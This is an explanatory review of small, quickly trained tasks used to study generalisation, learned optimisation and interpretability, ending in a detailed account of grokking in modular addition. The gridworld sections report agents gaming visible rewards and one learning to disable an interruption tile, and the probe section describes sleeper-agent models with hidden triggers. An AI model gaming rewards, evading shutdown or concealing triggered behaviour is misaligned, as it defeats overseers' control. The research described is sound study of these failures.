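# Small, Fast-Training Tasks as Testbeds for Learned Optimisation and Generalisation

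## What are small, fast-training tasks, and why study them?

A small task is a narrow problem on which researchers can train a neural network with little enough compute to repeat the run many times. Examples include adding two numbers modulo 97, fitting a linear function to a few dozen points, pushing boxes around a ten-by-ten warehouse, and finding the most deeply nested bracket in a string. Ordinary programs already do these tasks, so nobody needs a neural network for them. Researchers use them as testbeds, fixing the data, the network and the measurements to study a question about learning in general.

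Researchers use small tasks because the systems people most want to understand are hard to experiment on. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, takes weeks to train on dozens of machines, each with several graphics processors (GPUs), and outsiders usually cannot see the training data. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) gives both facts as reasons for studying small models instead. The whole study, more than 1,700 training runs on networks of about a million parameters, took little more than a day on one multi-GPU machine.

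### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a sentence or a picture of a game board, and produces an output, such as the next word or a move. Training sets the parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are, and gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times.

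The parameters start at random values, and the training examples are usually chosen at random too. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed are the same experiment with different random choices. Hyperparameters are the settings chosen before training starts, such as the number of layers or the size of each step.

Many of the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of symbols and combines information from different positions in it. Agents that play games mostly learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, without anyone supplying the correct move.

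### Generalisation and learned optimisation

A network with enough parameters can memorise its training data, so a low training loss is little evidence of generalisation, which is correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. Generalisation is in-distribution when the new inputs come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different source or range. A network that does well in distribution can still fail out of distribution. Valle and Reid trained transformers to read strings of 32 bracket pairs and output the path to the deepest one. Networks trained only on strings nested 16 deep got 99.8% of new strings of that kind right, but 0.0% of strings of the same length with a different depth. Training on a mixture of depths helped a great deal, but the score was still only about 51% when the test strings were nested deeper than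 any in the mixture.

Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches among possible parameter settings for ones that score well, but the network it produces need not be an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching, so it is not an optimiser. Neural networks that classify images are generally not optimisers either.

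Training could also find a network that does run a search, say by predicting where various plans would lead and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* as the opposite of *meta*). The base objective is the quantity that the training process minimises or maximises, and the mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search optimises for. No programmer writes the mesa-objective; it only has to have produced good scores on the training data, and more than one objective may do that. They give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there. The two objectives lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, and an agent that competently heads for the red objects shows goal misgeneralisation.

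Whether a network is a mesa-optimiser depends on its internal structure, so its behaviour alone cannot settle the question. The definition is also strict, because it requires internal search. Hubinger, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define" and described this definition as one choice among several. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle and found that it stores a plan of its future moves and acts on it. They found no sign that it compares alternative plans, and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in that sense. A network might also find the best answer to a regression problem by using something like a formula, without searching. The broader term "learned optimisation" also covers these cases. It refers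 to a trained network internally searching for, or computing, an output that scores well on some objective.

### What a small task offers

For some small tasks, researchers know the correct computation in advance. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) gave transformers inputs and outputs from a hidden linear function and asked for its value at a new point. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, is optimal for this problem. They could therefore compare the network's error with the smallest error any method could achieve, and the two were close.

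They had also generated every training example themselves, which let them rule out memorisation with a simple calculation. They had trained the network on 32 million hidden functions. Always answering with the best-fitting of those functions would have given an error of around 0.2, while the network's error, given 40 examples, was below 0.001. Nobody could do this calculation for a model trained on a large part of the public internet. Games allow similar control over the data. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that builds each level from a seed, so researchers can decide exactly how many levels an agent trains on and can always generate new ones for testing.

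Some arithmetic tasks are small enough to test completely. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on tables of operations modulo 97. The full addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, so they could train on a fraction of it and check all the rest. Their title refers to generalisation that appears long after the network has fitted its training data. Most small tasks can't be tested this completely. There are far too many bracket strings to list, for example, so Valle and Reid rely on the weaker property that a short program can check any single answer exactly.

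Small tasks also make it practical to repeat an experiment many times. Valle and Reid saw networks alternate between total failure and perfect success depending only on the starting parameters and the sampling of the data. A researcher who could afford only one run would have reported whichever result came up. Valle and Reid averaged every figure over ten seeds.

A simple setting also leaves fewer possible explanations for a result. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives this as a reason for confining its agents to boards of at most ten by ten cells. At the other extreme, some researchers fine-tune an existing language model, training it a little further on narrow data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) uses fine-tuning to study how far bad behaviour learned from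 one kind of request spreads to others. The table lists the main families, with one representative study for each.

| Family | Typical network | Training cost | Question it serves | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Transformer, about 400,000 parameters (not counting those that encode the symbols) | 100,000 updates on one GPU | When does a network stop memorising and start generalising? | Power and colleagues |
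| Regression | Transformer, 0.2 to 9.5 million parameters | 500,000 updates, mostly 5 to 20 hours on one GPU | Can a network learn a method of learning? | Garg and colleagues |
| Puzzles | Network with a memory, 1.29 million parameters | 2 billion game steps | Do networks learn to plan? | Taufeeque and colleagues |
| Gridworlds | Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1 million game steps for each of 20 seeds | Does an agent do what its designers meant? | Leike and colleagues |
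| Formal languages | Transformer, about 1 million parameters | Over 1,700 runs in little more than a day on one multi-GPU machine | Does a learned rule extend to longer or deeper inputs? | Valle and Reid |
| Fine-tuned language models | 7 to 14 billion parameters | About 4,100 training prompts for each narrow dataset, adjusting only a small set of added parameters | How far does a narrowly trained behaviour spread? | Askin and colleagues |

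A task is "small" here if another training run takes little compute, though some tasks in the table fit this definition only loosely. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed after training that a rounding mistake had carried their networks about three million steps past the intended two billion, and decided that retraining was not worth it. Training length also varies a lot among games. The agents in *CoinRun* (2023) trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, two hundred times as long as the gridworld agents. Formal languages take so little compute that *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) covers 125 of them, with 10,000 training words for each.

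Fine-tuning is quick only because someone else has already trained the model, so the experimenter controls just the last stage of training. Askin and colleagues therefore added a second experiment, in which they trained a much smaller model from scratch on an invented language whose topics and tasks they had designed.

### The 2017 gridworlds and MNIST-1D

In November 2017, the AI laboratory DeepMind released nine gridworlds, chessboard-like environments for testing whether reinforcement-learning agents behave safely. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) presented them to a general audience. Each environment has a reward, which the agent sees and trains on, and a performance function, which the agent never sees and which measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call it a specification problem when the two differ. They call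 it a robustness problem when the two are identical but the agent faces some other difficulty, such as a lava field that shifts by one row between training and test.

The boat race is a specification problem. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the hidden score counts its progress around the track. Stepping back and forth over one arrow earns as many points as completing a lap. In the off-switch environment, the short route crosses a tile that halts the agent half the time, and a button on a longer route disables that tile. The designers wanted agents not to press the button, but of the two standard learning algorithms they tried, A2C learned to press it and Rainbow took the short route. In the specification problems, both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score.

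Leike and colleagues called this unsurprising, and they raised the obvious objection that it is unfair to grade an agent on a score it cannot see. They answered that designers of real systems will also write incomplete rewards. That is fair, but the set-up nearly guaranteed the failures, so they reveal little about the two algorithms. Their lasting contribution was a way to measure the gap between what designers reward and what they want. They also proposed the gridworlds as minimal safety checks, arguing that an algorithm that misbehaves in them is unlikely to behave well in a complicated setting, but passing them is very weak evidence that an algorithm will behave well elsewhere.

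The environments are still in use. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives five of them to language-model agents, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts all nine to text. In the text version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps as intended.

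The scores can be misleading, though. In one environment, an agent that takes a shortcut loses 30 points if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The hidden score deducts the 30 points every time. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and any agent that does this will show a gap of about 15 points, even if it has never noticed the supervisor. GPT-5-mini's averages of 28.1 on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one are therefore not evidence that it misbehaved only when unsupervised. The hidden score can also make a model look better than it is. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score in the off-switch environment because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

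MNIST-1D came from a different worry, that research on the basic science of neural networks had come to use far more compute than it needed. In *Scaling down Deep Learning*, Greydanus (2020) compared MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digit images, to the fruit fly in genetics. But MNIST had become so easy that it barely separates models. A linear model classifies 94% of the images correctly, and better designs all exceed 99%. Greydanus replaced the images with one-dimensional curves of 40 points, about a twentieth of the size, made by shifting and stretching ten digit-like templates and adding noise. The dataset has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. On these curves, a linear model scores 32%, a simple neural network 68%, and a convolutional network, which applies the same local filter at every position, 94%.

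Greydanus wanted a dataset that would reproduce known puzzles at a scale small enough for one person to study. Double descent, in which enlarging a network first makes it worse on new inputs and then better again, took a few hours to reproduce. Lottery tickets took two days. These are sparse sub-networks that do as well as the full network or better when trained alone from their original starting values. The tickets kept their advantage when every curve was reversed but lost much more of it when the points were shuffled, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from connections between neighbouring points.

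### Three uses of a small task

Some small experiments aim only to show that something can happen. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger proposed training an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives lead to different behaviour. He thought a clear demonstration could help make the case that the problem was real. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports such a case. Agents were trained on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right. When the coin was moved elsewhere, they would miss it and run to the end of the level. One good example is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often or in which systems.

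Explaining how something happens takes more work, because the researcher has to examine the network's internals and usually alter them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) does this for part of the Sokoban network. It identifies groups of internal values that record which way a box will be pushed from each square, and learned weights that extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until there is a plan. Even a very good explanation of this kind covers only one network, and a different design, or a language model, may solve the same puzzle in another way.

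The third use, predicting what a larger system will do, needs the most evidence. The larger system differs in its data, its size and usually its training method, and any of these differences could remove or outweigh the effect seen in the small task. For example, Greydanus used MNIST-1D to learn a new activation function, the simple curve that a network applies to its internal values. It clearly beat the standard functions on MNIST-1D, but ranked in the middle on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, even though both are also tiny datasets by current standards. Garg and colleagues wrote that how far large language models learn from examples in the way their small transformers did was "still open". Answering such a question requires showing that the same cause is at work in the larger system, which in practice means measuring the effect at several sizes and then looking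 for it in the large model.

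## How do researchers find out what a small network has learned?

Several rules can give identical answers on all of a network's training data, so a good score there does not show which rule the network learned. Researchers build a test on which those rules give different answers. They train many copies of the network, sort them by how they behave on that test, and look inside them for the computation that produces the behaviour. Finally, they alter that computation to see whether the behaviour changes as their explanation predicts.

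### Separating rival rules by behaviour

Suppose a small network must sort pictures into two classes, and every training picture is either a red square (class A) or a blue circle (class B). The network can score 100% on these pictures by sorting by either colour or shape. Researchers can find out which rule it learned by testing it on red circles and blue squares. A network that sorts by colour puts a red circle in class A, while one that sorts by shape puts it in class B. The test should also include new red squares and blue circles, because a network that fails on those has not learned the task, and its answers on the mixed pictures are little evidence of which rule it follows.

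The researcher trains 20 networks that differ only in their random seed. Before looking at the results, she decides what will count as following colour, such as sorting at least 90% of each kind of mixed picture by colour. She checks each kind separately because other rules also fit the training data. For example, a network might answer A for anything red or square. It would then match the colour rule on every red circle and the shape rule on every blue square, so averaging over both kinds would make it look as if it were guessing.

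If 14 of 20 networks follow colour and the other six follow shape, the observed share for colour is 70%, but its 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from about 48% to 85%. Colour and shape could still be equally likely outcomes of this training process. If 140 of 200 networks follow colour, the interval is about a third as wide, from about 63% to 76%, and excludes an even split. At one minute per network, training the extra 180 takes three hours.

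The interval covers only variation between random seeds. All 200 networks share one design, one dataset and one set of hyperparameters, and a different learning rate might change the true share that follows colour. "Follows colour" also describes only how a network behaves on these pictures. A network that checks for red in one corner of the picture could pass the same test. Telling it apart from one that uses the colour of the whole object requires either more test pictures or an examination of the network's internals.

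### Probes

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a given quantity from them. A linear probe computes *Wh + b*, where *h* is the list of activations and *W* and *b* are the probe's own learned numbers, and turns the result into a prediction. If it can tell squares from circles in new pictures using only the second layer's activations, that layer contains information about shape. The researcher has to train this probe on the mixed pictures, because shape and colour always agree in the original ones, and a "shape" probe trained on those might be detecting colour.

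Even a well-designed probe for shape can succeed on a network that sorts by colour. Early layers carry much of the picture forward, including its outlines, and later layers may never use them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add, in their survey of methods for studying networks' internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property, or may be powerful enough to compute the property on its own.

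A control task helps separate what the network has learned from what the probe can learn by itself. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, most of its accuracy comes from its own capacity. Probing an untrained network gives another useful baseline, since random layers also preserve much of the input. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the information may be there in a form that a simple probe can't read.

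For some purposes, such as monitoring, it is enough to show that the information is present in the network. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a linear detector from contrasting pairs of prompts that need not contain the trigger or the bad behaviour. The detector scored a triggered input higher than an ordinary one in over 99% of comparisons. Claims about how a network reaches its answer need more evidence. In the Sokoban work, for instance, probes that read out future moves were only the first part of the case for planning.

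### Intervening on the network

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing the activations that carry it and measuring the effect on the output.

| Test | What the researcher does | What the result reports |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another | How far the output moves towards the first input's output |
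| Ablation | Replaces an activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on some other input | How much accuracy falls, or how much the output changes |
| Amnesic probing | Removes the direction that a probe reads | How much performance on the main task falls |
| Steering | Adds a multiple of a chosen direction | How much the behaviour changes at each strength |

In the colour example, a researcher using patching would first run the network on a red circle, which it puts in class A, and save the second layer's activations. She would then copy part of them into a run on a blue circle. If the answer flips from B to A, that part carries enough information to change the decision. She can repeat the test with a red circle and a red square. If the answer stays the same and the patched activations encode shape, she has evidence that the network does not sort by shape.

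Patching an activation from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Researchers measure the effect as a change in accuracy, in the gap between the network's raw scores for two answers, or in KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Raw divergences are hard to compare across tasks, so *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) divides the increase caused by patching one component by the increase caused by replacing the whole input. A score of 0 means the patch did no damage, and 1 means it did as much damage as replacing the whole input.

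Amnesic probing turns a probe into a causal test. If the probe reads direction *w*, the researcher replaces the activation *h* with *h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w*, which removes the component along *w* without changing the rest. A large fall in performance suggests that the network was using the information, provided the subtraction did not damage anything else. If performance holds up, the network may still have been using the information, because, as with ordinary ablation, it can rely on a second copy elsewhere.

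A good ablation experiment tests for two opposite effects. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first symbol of the prompt indicated which rule applied. Under one rule, the network had to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copy whatever followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten networks learned both rules. The researchers then ablated the attention heads, which move information between positions, in the last three of the four layers. Separately, they ablated the MLP blocks in those layers, which process each position on its own. In six of the seven networks, removing the heads impaired copying but spared recall from the table, and removing the MLP blocks impaired recall but spared copying. General damage from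 ablation would not explain that pattern.

To steer a network, researchers usually take its average activation on one kind of input, subtract the average on another, and add the resulting direction to the network's activations. Adding the "red minus blue" direction while a colour-following network processes a blue picture should push it towards class A. Researchers have used the same method to make chat models refuse more or fewer requests. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found on one dataset may not work on another, and that it may change the behaviour through a pathway the network does not normally use. Successful steering is evidence that a direction can influence the behaviour, but it does not explain how the network produces it.

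### Measurements during training

Researchers can also save copies of the network, called checkpoints, as it trains and apply any of these tests to each one. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) follows a transformer across 150 checkpoints as it learns an artificial grammar. The network learned the broadest categories of words first and did not have all the narrowest ones until step 134,000.

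Overall loss often doesn't show when a model gains a particular ability. Barez and colleagues describe 2022 work in which Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token of a text (a token is a word or part of one) with the loss on the 50th. The difference measures how much a model gains from a longer context. It changed sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. Induction heads formed in the same period. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next.

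Two things happening together is weak evidence that one caused the other, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form the induction mechanism. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. Researchers can also restart training several times from one checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time. In the colour example, this would show roughly when a network's reliance on colour becomes fixed.

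A progress measure is a number computed from the network's internals that changes gradually as a mechanism forms. Researchers usually work out the finished mechanism first, then measure how much of it was present at each checkpoint. In modular addition, these measures show that the generalising circuit grows while test accuracy is still close to chance. This helps explain a completed run, but a measure designed after the outcome is known has not predicted it. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective in this way.

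Researchers can measure the local learning coefficient without knowing the mechanism in advance. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can produce the same function. The coefficient describes the region around the trained parameters where the loss is higher by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of that region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ (leaving aside a logarithmic factor), where λ is the coefficient.

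With one parameter *w* and a loss of *w*², the settings with loss below ε lie within √ε of zero, so the coefficient λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the minimum is flatter, the settings lie within ε^(1/4) of zero, and λ is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in *d* parameters has λ = *d*/2, so the coefficient behaves like half the number of parameters the solution depends on. Two networks with the same loss can have very different coefficients, and the one with the lower coefficient has the simpler solution in this sense.

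For real networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameter settings near the trained ones. *From Global to Local* (2025) checks the sampling methods on networks for which a formula gives the exact value. In transformers, the curve of estimated λ over training bends at points that match recognisable events. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in a small language model. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Next, attention heads that look back one token began to form, followed by induction heads. A fifth stage was also detectable, but nobody had determined what mainly changed in it.

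Estimating the coefficient separately for each attention head in a two-layer transformer also led Wang and colleagues to discover a previously undocumented circuit that memorises common token sequences. But the method takes a lot of computation, and Barez and colleagues know of no case beyond toy models, nor of any in which the coefficient predicted a transition before it happened.

### Testing the tools on networks with known internals

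Researchers usually have no known correct explanation of a trained network to check an interpretability tool's explanation against. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler of the same name that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. Because researchers know how the compiled network works, they can tell when a tool explains it incorrectly. For example, one program reports, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP layer writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages those values up to the current position.

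Compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own reserved space, so a tool could do well on them and still fail on an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues therefore used Tracr networks as templates for training new ones. During training, they replaced activations from one input with those from another in both networks, and penalised the new network when a swap had a different effect from the corresponding swap in the template. An earlier version of this method let components outside the intended circuit influence the output, so they also penalised this influence. InterpBench contains 86 of these transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. Training one usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU.

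Here, a circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes, clearly beat subnetwork probing, although neither was clearly better in an earlier comparison on a few tasks. ACDC's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of EAP with integrated gradients, which estimates each connection's importance from the network's gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes).

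That ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They noticed that the gradients were unusually small, possibly because they had trained every network until it matched its template perfectly, and small gradients would handicap subnetwork probing and the basic version of EAP. The answer key is also imperfect, since replacing activations with zero revealed effects outside the supposed circuits. Each network runs only one small algorithm. Gupta and colleagues present the benchmark as a minimum standard, reasoning that a tool that fails on it won't be reliable on a large language model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components across 84 circuits to test whether AI agents can work out what each component does.

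### How much a circuit depends on the method

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it preserves the model's output when they replace the activations outside it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence and counted a circuit as better if it performed better on new prompts. In most tasks, this meant giving the same answer as the full model more often. In one task, where a language model has to complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one, it meant producing a later year more often. The more faithful circuit was the worse one in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced the outside activations with values from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros.

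Their standard for "better" also relies on replacement values from other prompts, so the second figure partly reflects a difference between two kinds of ablation. But even when the faithfulness measure and the standard used the same kind, the circuit rated more faithful was the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits from four discovery methods.

How researchers compare two circuits can matter even more. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short artificial proofs, then listed the ten most important attention heads in an ordinary network and in one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The overlap (shared heads divided by all heads on either list) was 0.666 when the software broke tied scores by the order in which it listed the heads, but 0.028 when it broke them at random. Many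 heads had tied scores, and the fixed order favoured the same ones in both networks, so the higher figure was not strong evidence of a common mechanism.

Low overlap can be just as misleading, because circuits with different connections don't necessarily use different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of words, and they varied only how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found for only one frequency group helped on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group.

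Repeating the extraction with fresh words of the same frequency also changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three attempts, although the circuits were about equally accurate on each other's test data. A model often has several routes that could each perform the task, and ACDC keeps whichever one survives its sequence of removals. Connections that appeared for at least three of the five word samples recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest, so it is sensible to run the extraction several times and keep the connections that recur.

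This result would mean little if the method could not detect real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues had built the two-rule task as a control. In the six networks that passed the ablation check, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. But copying from the prompt and recalling a table are very different computations, so the control does not show that the method would detect a subtler difference.

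## Why does a network trained on modular arithmetic generalise long after it has memorised?

Researchers have come closer to a full account of what a small network learns, and when, for modular arithmetic than for any other task. They broadly agree that the network quickly memorises the training examples, slowly builds a general rule, and ends up relying on the rule. They disagree about why the rule takes longer to develop and why the network ends up using it instead of the memorised answers.

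Arithmetic modulo *p* keeps only the remainder after division by *p*, which is why ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock on a 12-hour clock. Power and colleagues wrote every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbols showed that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, they trained a transformer on half of the possible equations for division modulo 97 and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, so the common practice of stopping when test loss starts to rise would have produced a network that had not generalised.

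Delays this long are typical only when the training data are barely sufficient. With more data, training and test accuracy rise closer together. Power and colleagues measured this effect on a table showing how permutations of five objects combine. When the training set was 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%. On some other rules, networks never generalised within the steps allowed. They failed on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 even when trained on 95% of its table.

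### What the network computes

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the finished algorithm for addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalised after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The algorithm places numbers around a circle and adds their angles:

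1. The network turns the input *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is called a frequency.
2. It multiplies these values to get the angle of the sum, using the school identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right remainder.
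4. It adds up these scores over a few different frequencies and picks the highest total.

The remainder needs no separate step, because 113 steps around the circle lead back to the start.

A smaller modulus makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 6, so the sum is 9 and the right answer is 2. With *k* = 1, the cosines of the two inputs are −0.90 and 0.62 and the sines are 0.43 and −0.78. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97 for the sum, which is exactly the point where 2 sits on the circle. The scores are:

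| Candidate answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

A single frequency already gives the right answer the highest score, but the next-highest scores are close. Adding a second frequency increases the gap from 0.38 to 1.60, because both waves peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Extra frequencies matter much more at *p* = 113, where any single frequency gives the second-best answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

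The evidence for this algorithm is unusually good. A weighted sum of five cosine terms accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores, one for each candidate answer to each input pair. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions clearly worse, but removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. If the explanation were only roughly right, keeping just those five frequencies would normally have reduced accuracy. Nanda and colleagues also found ten directions in the MLP layer that carry the sines and cosines of the sum. When they removed only those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing all 113 answers with equal probability.

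Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much the network relied on them at each point in training. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training data without using these frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, deleting them increasingly harmed performance on the training data, so the network was already shifting to the general rule even though its test loss stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the test loss suddenly fell and the overall size of the parameters dropped sharply. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase cleanup and attribute it to weight decay, which constantly shrinks parameters towards zero during training and here removed what was left of the memorised answers. The jump in test accuracy is therefore a misleading sign of when the network learned to add, because it comes well after the shift to the general rule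 began.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks compute the same answers somewhat differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two very similar one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the clock. In the other, they fixed the attention to weight the two inputs equally, which made it hard for the network to multiply them. That network used a method they call the pizza. It averaged the two points on the circle, and the line from the centre through their midpoint determines the sum.

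The clock's score for *c* is cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), and the pizza's is the same number multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|. The extra factor is small when *a* and *b* lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. With 3 and 6 modulo 7 and *k* = 1, the factor is 0.22, so the right answer scores 0.22 and its neighbours 0.14. At *k* = 2 they are no longer nearly opposite, and adding the scores from both circles gives 1.12 for the right answer and 0.36 for the runner-up. A pizza network therefore depends heavily on having several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in theirs, accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while the clock network still had perfect accuracy with three.

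They could tell the two methods apart without relying on the pictures, by measuring how well each formula fit the second network's scores. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the clock formula only about 75%. Some of their other networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, combined the clock and pizza methods, or arranged the numbers on something other than a circle. With the same training data, changing the network's width or the strength of its attention was enough to switch the method.

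How different the methods are depends on the level of description. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one procedure. Each neuron responds to a wave of a single frequency, so it is active for a set of evenly or nearly evenly spaced answers. No single neuron identifies the correct answer, but the sets overlap only at that answer. McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several different divisions. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

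McCracken and colleagues prove that, under this account, the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to lead comfortably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough at modulus 113 for the right answer to lead by a tenth of its own score at least half the time. A modulus of one million needs only twelve. The number of frequencies learned by clocks, pizzas and ordinary multilayer networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. But a network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each symbol) learns every available frequency.

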